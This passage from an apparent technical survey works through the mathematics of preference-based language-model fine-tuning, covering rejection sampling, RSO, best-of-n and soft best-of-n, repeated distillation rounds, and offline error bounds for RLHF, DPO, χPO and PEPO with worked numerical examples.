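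A right-or-wrong checker avoids this problem because its maximum is known. Dai and Du consider the limit of small β, where the filter accepts only correct answers. The accepted responses then follow the reference model's distribution conditioned on being correct, and the expected number of draws per accepted response is one over the model's success rate.

With graded rewards, rejection sampling can require too many draws to be practical. Xiong and colleagues consider a reward gap of 1 between a typical response and the best one, with β = 0.1. The acceptance rate is then exp(−10), or about 0.00004, so one accepted response takes about 22,000 draws and a pair takes twice as many.

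This is the worst case for an average gap of that size, and it arises only when good responses are extremely rare. In the three-response example, the average reward is 1.3 below the best, yet at β = 0.1 the filter accepts 20% of draws because the reference model produces C that often.

### RSO: filtered responses for a preference loss

Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the filter to choose pairs for a preference loss. It has five steps:

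1. Fit a ranking model to human comparisons. The model reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better.
2. Convert its output into a reward, namely the log-odds that a response beats a baseline response, which in practice is a random one from the fine-tuned model. Under Bradley–Terry these log-odds are a reward difference, so the choice of baseline only shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount.
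3. Draw 64 candidate responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model.
4. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability exp((r − m)/β), where m is the highest reward among those still in the pool at the start of the pass and β = 0.5. Remove the accepted ones and repeat until there are eight.
5. Form pairs from the accepted responses, label them with the ranking model, and train on them with the DPO loss or a hinge loss, which stops pushing on a pair once the winner leads by a set margin.

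The exact DPO minimiser is the same for every source of pairs that covers the same responses. Liu and colleagues' argument that maximum-likelihood estimation of the optimal policy requires pairs drawn from that policy is therefore too strong if taken literally. They themselves observe that the preference formula does not depend on the distribution of the responses. The case for RSO has to rest on finite data and imperfect models, where accurate comparisons among the optimal policy's most likely responses plausibly help.

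RSO also uses different weights in the filter and the loss. The filter uses β = 0.5, while the loss replaces β with γ, set to 0.05 by default. If labels followed Bradley–Terry frequencies, exactly minimising the DPO loss would therefore give the tilted policy at a weight of 0.05, which differs from the policy that supplies the pairs. If the higher-scoring response always won its pair, the loss would have no finite minimiser, so training would not target the policy that supplies the pairs in that case either.

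The candidates' distribution also differs from the reference model's. Liu and colleagues sample at temperature 0.7, which raises each token probability to the power 1/0.7 and renormalises, and allow only the 40 most likely tokens at each position. If A, B and C in the example were single tokens, this temperature would change their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.571, 0.275 and 0.154. An exact filter at β = 1 would then return C 46% of the time instead of 53%.

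The fixed number of candidates matters more. Liu and colleagues prove that their sampler matches the tilted policy as the number of candidates goes to infinity. To accept at least eight of 64 candidates on average, an exact filter needs an acceptance rate of at least one in eight, and so a coverage coefficient of at most 8. In the case with 22,000 draws per acceptance, the filter would accept 0.003 responses on average.

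RSO still returns eight responses because it compares candidates with the best one left in the pool, rather than the best possible response, so the standard drops each time the best candidate leaves the pool. As β goes to zero, RSO returns the top eight of the 64 candidates. Xiong and colleagues warn that such samples can approximate the target poorly, and that training on them can give worse results than ordinary DPO.

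The algorithm also requires the accepted responses to be distinct. In the three-response example, requesting three responses would therefore always return A, B and C once each, whatever the rewards. This hardly matters for long responses, because exact repeats are rare.

### Reaching a small β in stages

Xiong and colleagues propose multi-step RSO to keep the acceptance rate up. It moves through a sequence of tilted policies with decreasing weights β₁ > β₂ > … > β_N = β, each of which serves as the proposal for the next. To turn samples for β₁ into samples for β₂, the filter accepts a response with probability

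exp((r(y) − r_max) · (1/β₂ − 1/β₁)).

With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, their rule gives 11 stages. If the stages are equally spaced in 1/β, the weights are 1.1, 0.55, 0.37 and so on down to 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every stage accepts at least exp(−10/11), or about 40%, of its draws.

These rates multiply, however, so passing one batch of reference responses through all 11 filters would leave the same fraction as a single strict filter. The stages save draws only if a model can produce fresh responses from each intermediate policy, so every stage but the last has to end in training. If training is exact and every stage needs the same number of accepted responses, the total is at most about 27 draws per response in the final set, instead of 22,000, but this takes ten intermediate training runs. If one of those runs reduces the probability of a good response to zero, no later filter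 can recover it.

### Best-of-n has a different distribution

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no β. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its distribution for distinct rewards. Let F(y) be the reference probability of a response that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability of one that scores strictly lower. The result of best-of-n scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)^n. Hence the probability of returning y itself is

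F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063, B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.347, and C with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.590. The table compares these probabilities with those of the tilted policy at β = 1 and at the β that gives the same KL as best-of-4.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
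| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.528 | 0.560 |
| Tilted, β ≈ 0.72 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 1.550 | 0.560 |

No choice of β turns the tilted policy into best-of-4. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, so the tilted policy's log-ratios to the reference must be evenly spaced too. The log-ratios for best-of-4 are −2.08, 0.15 and 1.08, with steps of 2.23 and 0.94. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, so raising the reward of C from 2 to 200 would not change best-of-4, but the tilted policy at β = 1 would then produce C almost every time.

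Best-of-n is, however, the exact optimum for a different reward, which Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) identify in *BOND*. When each response has a low probability, the formula above is close to n · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(n−1), which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((n − 1) log F(y)). This is the tilted policy with β = 1/(n − 1) for the reward log F(y), the logarithm of a response's quantile among reference responses. When responses have higher probabilities, the reward needs a correction of at most (log n)/(n − 1).

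This reward gives more weight to avoiding bad responses than to finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile adds 0.69 to the reward, while moving from the 98th to the 99th adds 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this weighting and the reward's dependence on ranks alone make it harder to exploit than a raw score.

*Faster WIND* (2024) cites a related result by Gui and colleagues. For a small fixed β and a suitable n, best-of-n approximately maximises the win rate against the reference model minus β times the KL divergence from it. When F(y) is near 1, log F(y) is close to F(y) − 1, and F(y) is roughly the chance that y beats a reference response. The two rewards therefore nearly agree, up to a constant, on the responses that get most of the probability when β is small.

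Best-of-n can return y only if y appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · π_ref(y). Its coverage coefficient relative to the reference is therefore at most n, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also shows. The same paper compares best-of-n with an approximate rejection sampler on identical draws. Best-of-n never gets the lower reward, because it returns the highest-reward response of the n and the sampler returns one of the same n. But its KL divergence from the reference may be larger, and the RLHF objective counts both reward and KL. At β = 1, best-of-4 in the example scores 0.968 on that objective, against 1.027 for the optimum.

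### Why the usual KL formula is only an upper bound

Researchers who plot reward against KL have often taken the KL of best-of-n from the reference model to be exactly

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is an upper bound. It is exact in an idealised case where every response has negligible probability. The quantile u of a reference response is then uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest of n quantiles has density n · u^(n−1). The log-ratio of this density to the uniform density is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under best-of-n, log u averages −1/n, so the log-ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n, which is the formula.

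Each response with positive probability occupies an interval of reward quantiles. To sample from the reference model, one can draw u uniformly from [0, 1] and return the response whose interval contains it. To sample from best-of-n, one can draw n such numbers and use the largest as u. The KL divergence between the two distributions of u is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Returning only the response discards u's position within the interval, and discarding information never increases a KL divergence, so the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

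In the three-response example with n = 4, the formula gives 0.636 and the true KL is 0.560. Beirami and colleagues give a case where the error grows without bound. If there are two equally likely responses, one better than the other, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2^(−n), so the KL approaches log 2, about 0.69, and never exceeds it. The formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

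The bound is nearly tight when repeats are unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64, the error is below 0.01 when δ is below about one in a million. Long free-form answers easily meet this condition, but one-word answers usually do not, and neither do answers to prompts that almost always get the same response from the model. In those cases the formula overstates the KL of best-of-n, so best-of-n looks less efficient than it is.

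### When best-of-n approaches the optimum

The fair comparison for best-of-n is the policy with the highest reward within the same KL, which is the tilted policy with β set to match that KL. The difference is small in the table, where best-of-4 earns 1.528 and the tilted policy 1.550, but it can be much larger with other rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three responses, which have reference probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 earns about 0.239, while the tilted policy with the same KL earns 0.318. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the middle response from 0.2 to about 0.5 because it ranks second, even though its reward is low. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the optimal trade-off between reward and KL only at around n = 50.

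Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the difference becomes negligible for long responses under three conditions:

- The model draws every token independently from the same distribution.
- The reward of a response is the sum of bounded rewards for its tokens.
- The number of draws grows exponentially with the length m, as n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL allowed per token.

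The expected rewards of best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum are then asymptotically equal. The proof uses a result related to the shortfall identity to show that the distributions are also close. If a policy satisfies the KL limit and its expected reward is within ε of the optimal reward, its KL from the optimum is at most ε/β.

Real text violates the first condition because each token depends on the ones before it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, replace it with the weaker condition that text follows a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and a state can hold a fixed window of recent tokens. The reward must still be a sum of terms for neighbouring states. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the sequence length, goes to zero.

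This is weaker than it may sound. The total KL can still grow with length, provided it grows more slowly than length does. The required number of draws is also far too large to be practical. At a KL of 0.1 per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws and a 500-token response about 5 × 10²¹. With a fixed n such as 64, the allowed KL per token shrinks to zero as responses get longer, a case the theorem does not cover. The reward for a proof or a program is also rarely a sum over short stretches of text, since one wrong line can ruin the whole.

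Balasundaram and Rameshwar also determine when the two policies agree exactly for single-token responses with distinct rewards and matched KL. The gap between the maximum reward and a reference response's reward must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). A discrete vocabulary can't satisfy this exactly but can come close. For d equally likely tokens with a suitable logarithmic reward, the KL between the two policies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d².

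### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n reintroduces β in the selection step. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the i-th with probability proportional to exp(r(y_i)/β). With n fixed, it approaches best-of-n as β goes to zero and the reference model as β goes to infinity. With β fixed, it converges to the tilted policy as n grows.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a rate for this convergence. Let C be the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π*, which is the average form of the coverage coefficient. The paper states its bound in terms of the variance of exp(r/β), and in this notation it reads

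KL(π* ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)/n).

The three-response example has C ≈ 1.75 at β = 1, so the bound for n = 4 is 0.171. Enumerating all possible sets of four draws gives probabilities of 0.262, 0.338 and 0.401 for soft best-of-4 and an actual KL of 0.037. Soft best-of-4 stays closer to the reference model than the optimum does, because it can't select a good response that isn't among the four draws. It scores 0.990 on the RLHF objective, above best-of-4 and below the optimum. The bound falls in proportion to 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate holds in general.

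For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL is at most sinh(1/(2β))²/n for any reference model. With 64 draws, this bound guarantees a KL below 0.1 only for β above about 0.3. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 55,000 draws, so in the worst case the approximation needs at least as many draws as exact rejection sampling. Its practical advantage is that the number of draws is fixed in advance.

RSO's sampler is closely related to soft best-of-n. The two would be identical if RSO picked candidates from its pool at random, with replacement, and filtered them against the pool's best score until it accepted one. This suggests that when 64 candidates are too few for the target, RSO's output distribution is somewhere between the reference model and the tilted policy.

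### Supervised training on the selected responses

The samplers above produce responses, and a developer still has to get a model that writes them unaided. The simplest way is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the selected responses. Let q be their distribution. The training loss is the average of −log π_θ(y) over responses from q, and

−E_q[log π_θ(y)] = KL(q ‖ π_θ) + H(q),

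where the entropy H(q) does not depend on the weights θ. Supervised training therefore minimises the forward KL from the selected responses to the trained model. It reaches zero when π_θ equals q.

This recovers the RLHF optimum if selection is by exact rejection sampling, the policy class contains π*, every prompt has unlimited accepted responses, and training finds the global minimum. Unlike the DPO derivation, the argument needs no Bradley–Terry model, because it involves no comparisons once the reward is given. With best-of-n selection, the corresponding conditions lead to the best-of-n distribution, with the KL and reward calculated above.

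When the policy class does not contain π*, the result depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimises. The shortfall on the RLHF objective is β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*), which averages over the trained model's responses, while supervised training averages over the selected responses. Suppose the trained model puts 1% of its probability on a response that π* gives once in ten billion draws, and otherwise matches π* in proportion. The forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), is then 0.01, but the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), is 0.17. Supervised training barely penalises that response because it almost never appears in the data.

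Sessa and colleagues compared divergences on XSum, a news summarisation task, with a fine-tuned T5 model as the reference and best-of-8 as the target. They trained with forward KL alone, reverse KL alone, and an equal mixture of the two. The mixture reduced both divergences and reached log-quantile rewards similar to those of reverse KL alone, while forward KL alone reached lower rewards. The experiment is consistent with the calculation, but it covers only one task and one family of models.

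### What repeated rounds do

Developers often repeat selection and training. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, which repeats three steps until the reward stops rising. The current model generates K responses to each prompt in a batch, a reward model scores them to select the best, and supervised training on the selected responses updates the model. The next round samples from the updated model.

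If F(y) is the probability that a draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, the best of n draws scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. A second exact round raises this to the power n again, giving F(y)^(n²). As Sessa and colleagues note, k exact rounds of best-of-n are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-n^k from the original model when rewards are distinct. In the example, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16 and return C about 97% of the time. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024 but take only 20 draws per prompt. Sessa and colleagues use this to avoid a large n by repeatedly distilling best-of-2 from a reference that moves along with the trained model.

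Rejection sampling with an updated reference changes more slowly. Each exact round solves the KL-regularised problem, so Zhang and Zhang's result applies, and k rounds give the tilted policy at β/k. In the example, C reaches 0.925 after three rounds at β = 1. Multi-step RSO is designed to follow the same path. It runs 11 rounds at a weight of 1.1 and stops at an effective weight of 0.1.

In both cases the limit is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response, which is the stated target of RAFT in its basic form. The number of rounds takes over the role of β, so reporting only the β of each round doesn't show how far the final model was allowed to move. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the initial model as the reference in every round of their iterative DPO, so the exact optimum does not change and further rounds only add data. They contrast this with an iterative method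 by Hoang Tran that uses the previous round's model as the reference, which they liken to maximising reward without a penalty.

Dong and colleagues offer an optional KL term for RAFT, which ranks responses by r(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_t is the current model and π_ref the initial one. At the tilted policy, this adjusted reward is the same for every response, so the loop can stay there if ties are broken at random. Reaching that policy is harder, because ranking ignores the size of the differences. Suppose there are two responses, with a uniform reference, a reward gap of 1, β = 1 and K = 2. The tilted policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Exact rounds take its probability from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.56, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.88. The swings continue indefinitely, since even a tiny difference in adjusted reward triggers a full round of selection. Training only part of the way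 towards the selected responses in each round would make the swings smaller.

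## Error bounds for learning from a fixed set of comparisons

A developer with a fixed set of comparisons must estimate the reward from limited data. RLHF fits an explicit reward to the comparisons and DPO fits an implicit one, and both estimates contain errors. Error bounds give an upper limit on how much these errors can worsen the learned policy. This limit depends on how well the data cover the responses that the optimal and learned policies would give.

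### How reward errors become policy errors

Let r̂ be the estimated reward and π̂ its tilted policy. DPO fits this description too, because every policy is the tilted policy of its own implicit reward. Xiong and colleagues split the shortfall into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π̂).

The term E_π*[r − r̂] is large when the estimate r̂ undervalues the optimal policy's responses, and E_π̂[r̂ − r] is large when r̂ overvalues the learned policy's responses. The KL term can only reduce the shortfall. The labels keep the error small only on the data distribution, and none of the three terms is an average over that distribution.

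For example, suppose every response to a prompt has reward 0, so the reference model is already optimal. The reward estimate is correct except that it assigns 1 to a response the reference model gives once in a million draws. The mean squared error on reference responses is then one in a million. At β = 0.05, tilting multiplies the odds of that response by e^20, about 485 million, so the learned policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The undervaluation term is nearly zero, the overvaluation term is 0.998, and the KL term subtracts 0.309. The shortfall is therefore 0.689, even though no reward error exceeds 1.

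Tilting makes errors in the reward estimate r̂ matter more than their frequency suggests, because it raises the probability of responses that r̂ scores too high. Xiong and colleagues note that the learned policy π̂ depends on the same data as r̂, which makes the overvaluation term hard to control.

### Song and colleagues' separation theorem

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas KL-ball coverage is enough for RLHF. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference model and that the estimated reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on such responses. They consider this error bound the most one can hope for from supervised learning. Exact equivalence between DPO and RLHF would require the implicit reward to be right for every response, but fitting it to data makes it accurate only on average.

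The negative result uses three responses. The reference model produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃, so the optimal policy never produces y₃ either. Another policy assigns y₁ and y₂ each exp(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability and puts the remainder on y₃. Its reward estimates for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε, so the mean squared error is exactly ε. But because it sometimes produces y₃, its reverse KL is infinite and its objective is minus infinity. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 0.1, y₃ gets 9.5% of the probability.

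This policy gives y₁ and y₂ the correct probability ratio, so it has the same DPO loss as the optimal policy. Song and colleagues prove that IPO fails in the same way.

DPO does have a guarantee under global coverage. The shortfall is at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the global coverage coefficient. The proof drops the KL term and bounds the other two by the error in reward differences between one response from π* and one from π̂. Any such pair is at most C² times as likely as it would be if both responses came from the reference model, and taking the square root reduces this factor to C. With n comparisons, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

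This guarantee is vacuous for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of 10^(−470) or less, and C is at least about 10^470. Reducing C√ε below 0.1 would require an ε of about 10^(−942) and, ignoring constants, about 10^942 comparisons.

The coefficient is this large because it is defined without using any relation between responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which the model class relates them. Three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the reference is uniform, and log-probabilities are linear in the features up to a constant. The data compare only the first two responses. If the second has a reward one point higher than the first, the third must have a reward one point higher than the second, and DPO with β = 1 assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and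 0.665. Both responses in the data become less likely, and the third, which is the best, becomes more likely. Whether a language model generalises this well has to be tested empirically.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's output always lies between −R′ and R′. The tilted policy of such a reward has a reverse KL from the reference of at most 2R′/β, so it lies inside a KL ball of that radius. The same proof then bounds the shortfall by a constant times C_KL√ε, where C_KL is the coefficient for the ball.

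### What the separation owes to its assumptions

Restricting policies to the KL ball can leave the coefficient C_KL barely below the global one. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ball has radius 20. It contains a policy that follows the reference 98.2% of the time and otherwise gives a string of reference probability 10^(−470), since that policy's reverse KL is about 19.4. C_KL is therefore at least 10^468.

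RLHF does much better than this because its rewards are bounded. If r̂ lies between −1 and 1, its tilted policy gives each response at most exp(2/β) times its reference probability, which is about 485 million times at β = 0.1. If the true reward has the same range, the same limit applies to π*. Replacing C_KL with exp(2/β) in the proof leaves only one coverage assumption, that the data come from the reference model.

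Song and colleagues prove that DPO also satisfies the RLHF bound under the same restriction, when its policies are limited to a reverse KL of at most 2R′/β. They acknowledge that their counterexample would defeat RLHF too if the reward model could score y₃ arbitrarily high. They justify treating the two methods differently because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during reinforcement learning, while DPO's policy class has no natural limit of this kind. This is a reasonable account of how people use the methods, but it means the separation comes from whether reward estimates are bounded. Their remedy is a DPO variant that adds such a limit by penalising the reverse KL on newly drawn responses. It did better than DPO in their training runs.

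The zero in the reference model matters less. A softmax output layer gives every string a positive probability, so no language model has an infinite reverse KL from such a reference. Huang and colleagues' version of DPO also rules out any policy that can produce responses the reference cannot. But suppose y₃ has reference probability 2^(−100) instead of zero, and all three responses have reward 0. The policy that puts 9.5% probability on y₃ now has a reverse KL of 6.3 and a shortfall of 0.63. The extra squared error on the data is about 10^(−29), too small to detect with any dataset. The failure is now finite but still serious. It depends on an implicit reward of 6.7 for y₃, which a bound of 1 would exclude.

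Bounded rewards don't protect RLHF or DPO from large losses. In the one-in-a-million example, all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reference model can produce every response, yet RLHF and DPO would both lose 0.689 if they used the same estimate.

### Pessimism and the DPO margin

To apply pessimism, Xiong and colleagues subtract an uncertainty Γ(x, y) from the fitted reward. They choose Γ so that, with high probability, the result never exceeds the true reward, which makes the overvaluation term at most zero. The remaining term, E_π*[r − r̂], is at most twice the average uncertainty over the optimal policy's responses. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough, because the data only need to cover responses that π* gives. The same argument works with any other comparison policy in place of π*.

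The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in known features. It measures uncertainty as a distance in feature space, relative to the feature differences in the data. This uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, when the comparisons cover the relevant directions. One version of the method penalises the uncertainty of a whole policy at once. This version also guarantees that the learned policy is no worse than a chosen baseline policy, whatever the data cover.

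The version that penalises single responses can be written as a DPO loss. The target is the tilted policy of the fitted reward minus Γ, so the fitted reward equals the implicit reward plus Γ, up to a constant for each prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives, for each pair,

−log σ(r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) + Γ(x, y_w) − Γ(x, y_l)),

where r̂_θ is the implicit reward. (The paper prints this loss without its minus sign.) Suppose one response beats another 73% of the time, so that the reward gap is 1, and their uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.1. The implicit reward gap then settles at 0.6 instead of 1, because the better response is also the less well known.

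The margin enters the loss only for responses in the training pairs, but uncertainty is greatest for responses outside them. This weakness is not apparent in the linear theory. The equivalence with pessimistic RLHF holds when every policy in the class is a tilted policy of some reward minus Γ, which builds caution about unseen responses into the class. An ordinary language model does not have this structure. There is also no agreed way to calculate Γ for a neural network, which Xiong and colleagues call an open problem. They point to a heuristic by Coste and colleagues, who train five reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance in the models' scores.

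### χPO: a penalty that tracks the error

Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism without estimating uncertainty. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Let ρ be the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Where DPO uses β log ρ, χPO uses βφ(ρ) with φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ, so the loss for a pair is

−log σ(βφ(ρ_w) − βφ(ρ_l)).

The difference inside σ is clipped to [−2R, 2R], where R is the maximum reward. The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, and the added ρ comes from a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (ρ − 1)² over reference responses.

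The reason for this choice is a short calculation. Let e(y) be the error of the reward estimate. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| = E_ref[ρ · |e|] ≤ √(C_π · E_ref[e²]),

where C_π, the average of ρ over responses from π, is the average form of the coverage coefficient. It equals one plus twice the χ²-divergence. Penalising χ² therefore penalises the quantity that determines how far errors can grow between the data and the policy. With a mean squared error of ε and a charge of βC_π, the net gain from exploiting errors, √(C_π · ε) − βC_π, is never more than ε/(4β), however far the policy moves.

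The KL divergence offers no such protection because it grows only logarithmically in ρ. In the one-in-a-million example, a policy that always gives the overvalued response has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the reference, while its C_π is a million. With χPO's penalty at the same β of 0.05, the probability of that response would rise to about 18 times its reference value, or 0.0018%, instead of 99.8% under KL. In general, the optimum under χPO's penalty raises no response's probability by more than a factor of about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL.

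The logarithm stays in φ because the KL penalty it adds keeps all probabilities positive. Under a pure χ² penalty, a response's probability can be exactly zero, and the formula that expresses the reward through the policy then fails. The guarantee is the same for any positive weight on the KL penalty.

For n comparisons of responses from the reference model, and with β tuned to the comparison policy π*, the guarantee is

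E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · √(C_π* · log(|Π|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V is a bound on differences in χPO's implicit rewards. The factor e^(2R) reflects how little labels reveal about large reward gaps. Near a gap of 4.6, where labellers agree 99% of the time, changing the gap by 0.1 moves the win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. For R = 4.6, e^(2R) is about 9,900.

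The bound compares expected rewards without the KL penalty, so it does not measure the shortfall on the RLHF objective. As data accumulate at a fixed β, χPO converges to the optimum under its own mixed penalty, which is not the tilted policy. Realisability therefore requires the policy class to contain this optimum instead. The best β also depends on C_π*, which nobody knows in advance, and without it the error bound scales with C_π* rather than its square root.

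Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The table sets n = 100 and β = 0.1. Responses a₁ and a₂ are so rare that about 13% of datasets contain neither. Those datasets fit two reward functions equally well, so the estimate may be the wrong one.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
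| a₁ | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| a₂ | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| a₃ | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

Always giving a₀ earns 0.5. DPO earns 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.255, and χPO earns 0.47. Exact RLHF with this reward estimate would return the DPO policy, so the example does not support choosing RLHF over DPO.

The comparison at equal β favours χPO because the two penalties differ in strength. If β rises to 0.22, DPO's loss relative to a₀ falls from 0.30 to about 0.08. By the paper's formula, setting β = 1/log n makes DPO's loss on this problem shrink roughly as 1/√n, the rate guaranteed for χPO. The four-response case alone therefore does not show that DPO fails at every β. Huang and colleagues support that claim with a more elaborate construction in their appendix. In that construction, DPO also fails with the popular remedy of adding a supervised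 loss on good responses. Earlier guarantees for this remedy assumed a convex policy class, which language models do not form.

In their summarisation experiment, χPO's advantage over DPO was greatest where the theory predicts it, at small β and after long training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one epoch were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the noise. After four epochs they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four epochs, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons with the baseline and DPO won 0.5%. DPO was therefore about as good as χPO at its best setting, but its win rate fell much further at worse settings.

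Single-policy guarantees of this kind also depend on an underlying reward. Huang and colleagues prove that such guarantees are impossible for general preferences, when the goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2, yet every algorithm stays a fixed distance from the goal on at least one of them, however many comparisons it is given.

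### An ensemble for data of unknown origin

χPO's guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference model. In many public datasets they do not. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method that does not need them, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO).

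PEPO splits the comparisons into L parts and trains one policy on each, using a DPO loss with a small shift that makes the estimated reward gaps more cautious. For each response, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns, after a rescaling for each prompt, and normalises the result. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Without the rescaling, the minima are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which normalise to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the combined policy favours the response on which the two policies agree.

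Normalising over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the member it was drawn from. In the example, it accepts 80% of draws. Sampling takes longer when the members disagree more.

The theorem bounds the shortfall on the RLHF objective itself. Up to logarithmic factors and powers of R, it is at most the smaller of

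√(C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / n) and C_max · e^R · |X| · |A|² / (βn),

where C and C_max are the average and maximum forms of the coverage coefficient of π* relative to the true data distribution. The numbers of prompts |X| and responses |A| appear because the analysis treats each prompt and response separately. For 100-token texts, |A|² is about 10^940. So PEPO replaces global coverage by single-policy coverage, but the bound is just as empty for language models as Song and colleagues' bound for DPO. The theorem would also call for more than 7,500 ensemble members at that size, whereas the experiments used two or three.

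Those experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama model trained with PEPO on UltraFeedback beat the initial model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. The figures for Mistral-7B were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Barla and colleagues replaced the exact sampler with a token-by-token approximation, so the results support using an ensemble but do not test the procedure the theorem covers. They say the main open problem is proving a guarantee for general policy classes with unknown data distributions.

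### From 1/√n to 1/n

Most of the bounds above shrink as 1/√n, so halving the error requires four times the data. The KL penalty makes a faster rate possible because it curves the objective near the optimum, where a small error in the reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink as 1/n, so this shortfall can too. For example, with two responses, a uniform reference, β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, misjudging the gap by 0.1 lowers the objective by about 0.001, and misjudging it by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.00001.

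Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, express this as

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_mid[(r̂ − r)²],

where the average is over the tilted policy of some reward between r and r̂. This intermediate policy is the difficulty. It depends on the estimate, so the data might not cover it. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, the 2024 paper, had obtained the 1/n rate by requiring coverage of all policies.

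A pessimistic reward estimate removes the requirement. If r̂ never exceeds r, moving from r towards r̂ makes the responses with the largest errors less likely relative to the others. The average squared error is then greatest under π* itself, so single-policy coverage is enough. Zhao and colleagues use this in KL-PCB, an algorithm that fits a reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty bonus and returns the tilted policy. Its error falls as 1/n, multiplied by 1/β, the log-size of the reward class and a coverage measure for π*. The main analysis assumes noisy numerical rewards, and the paper obtains similar rates for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

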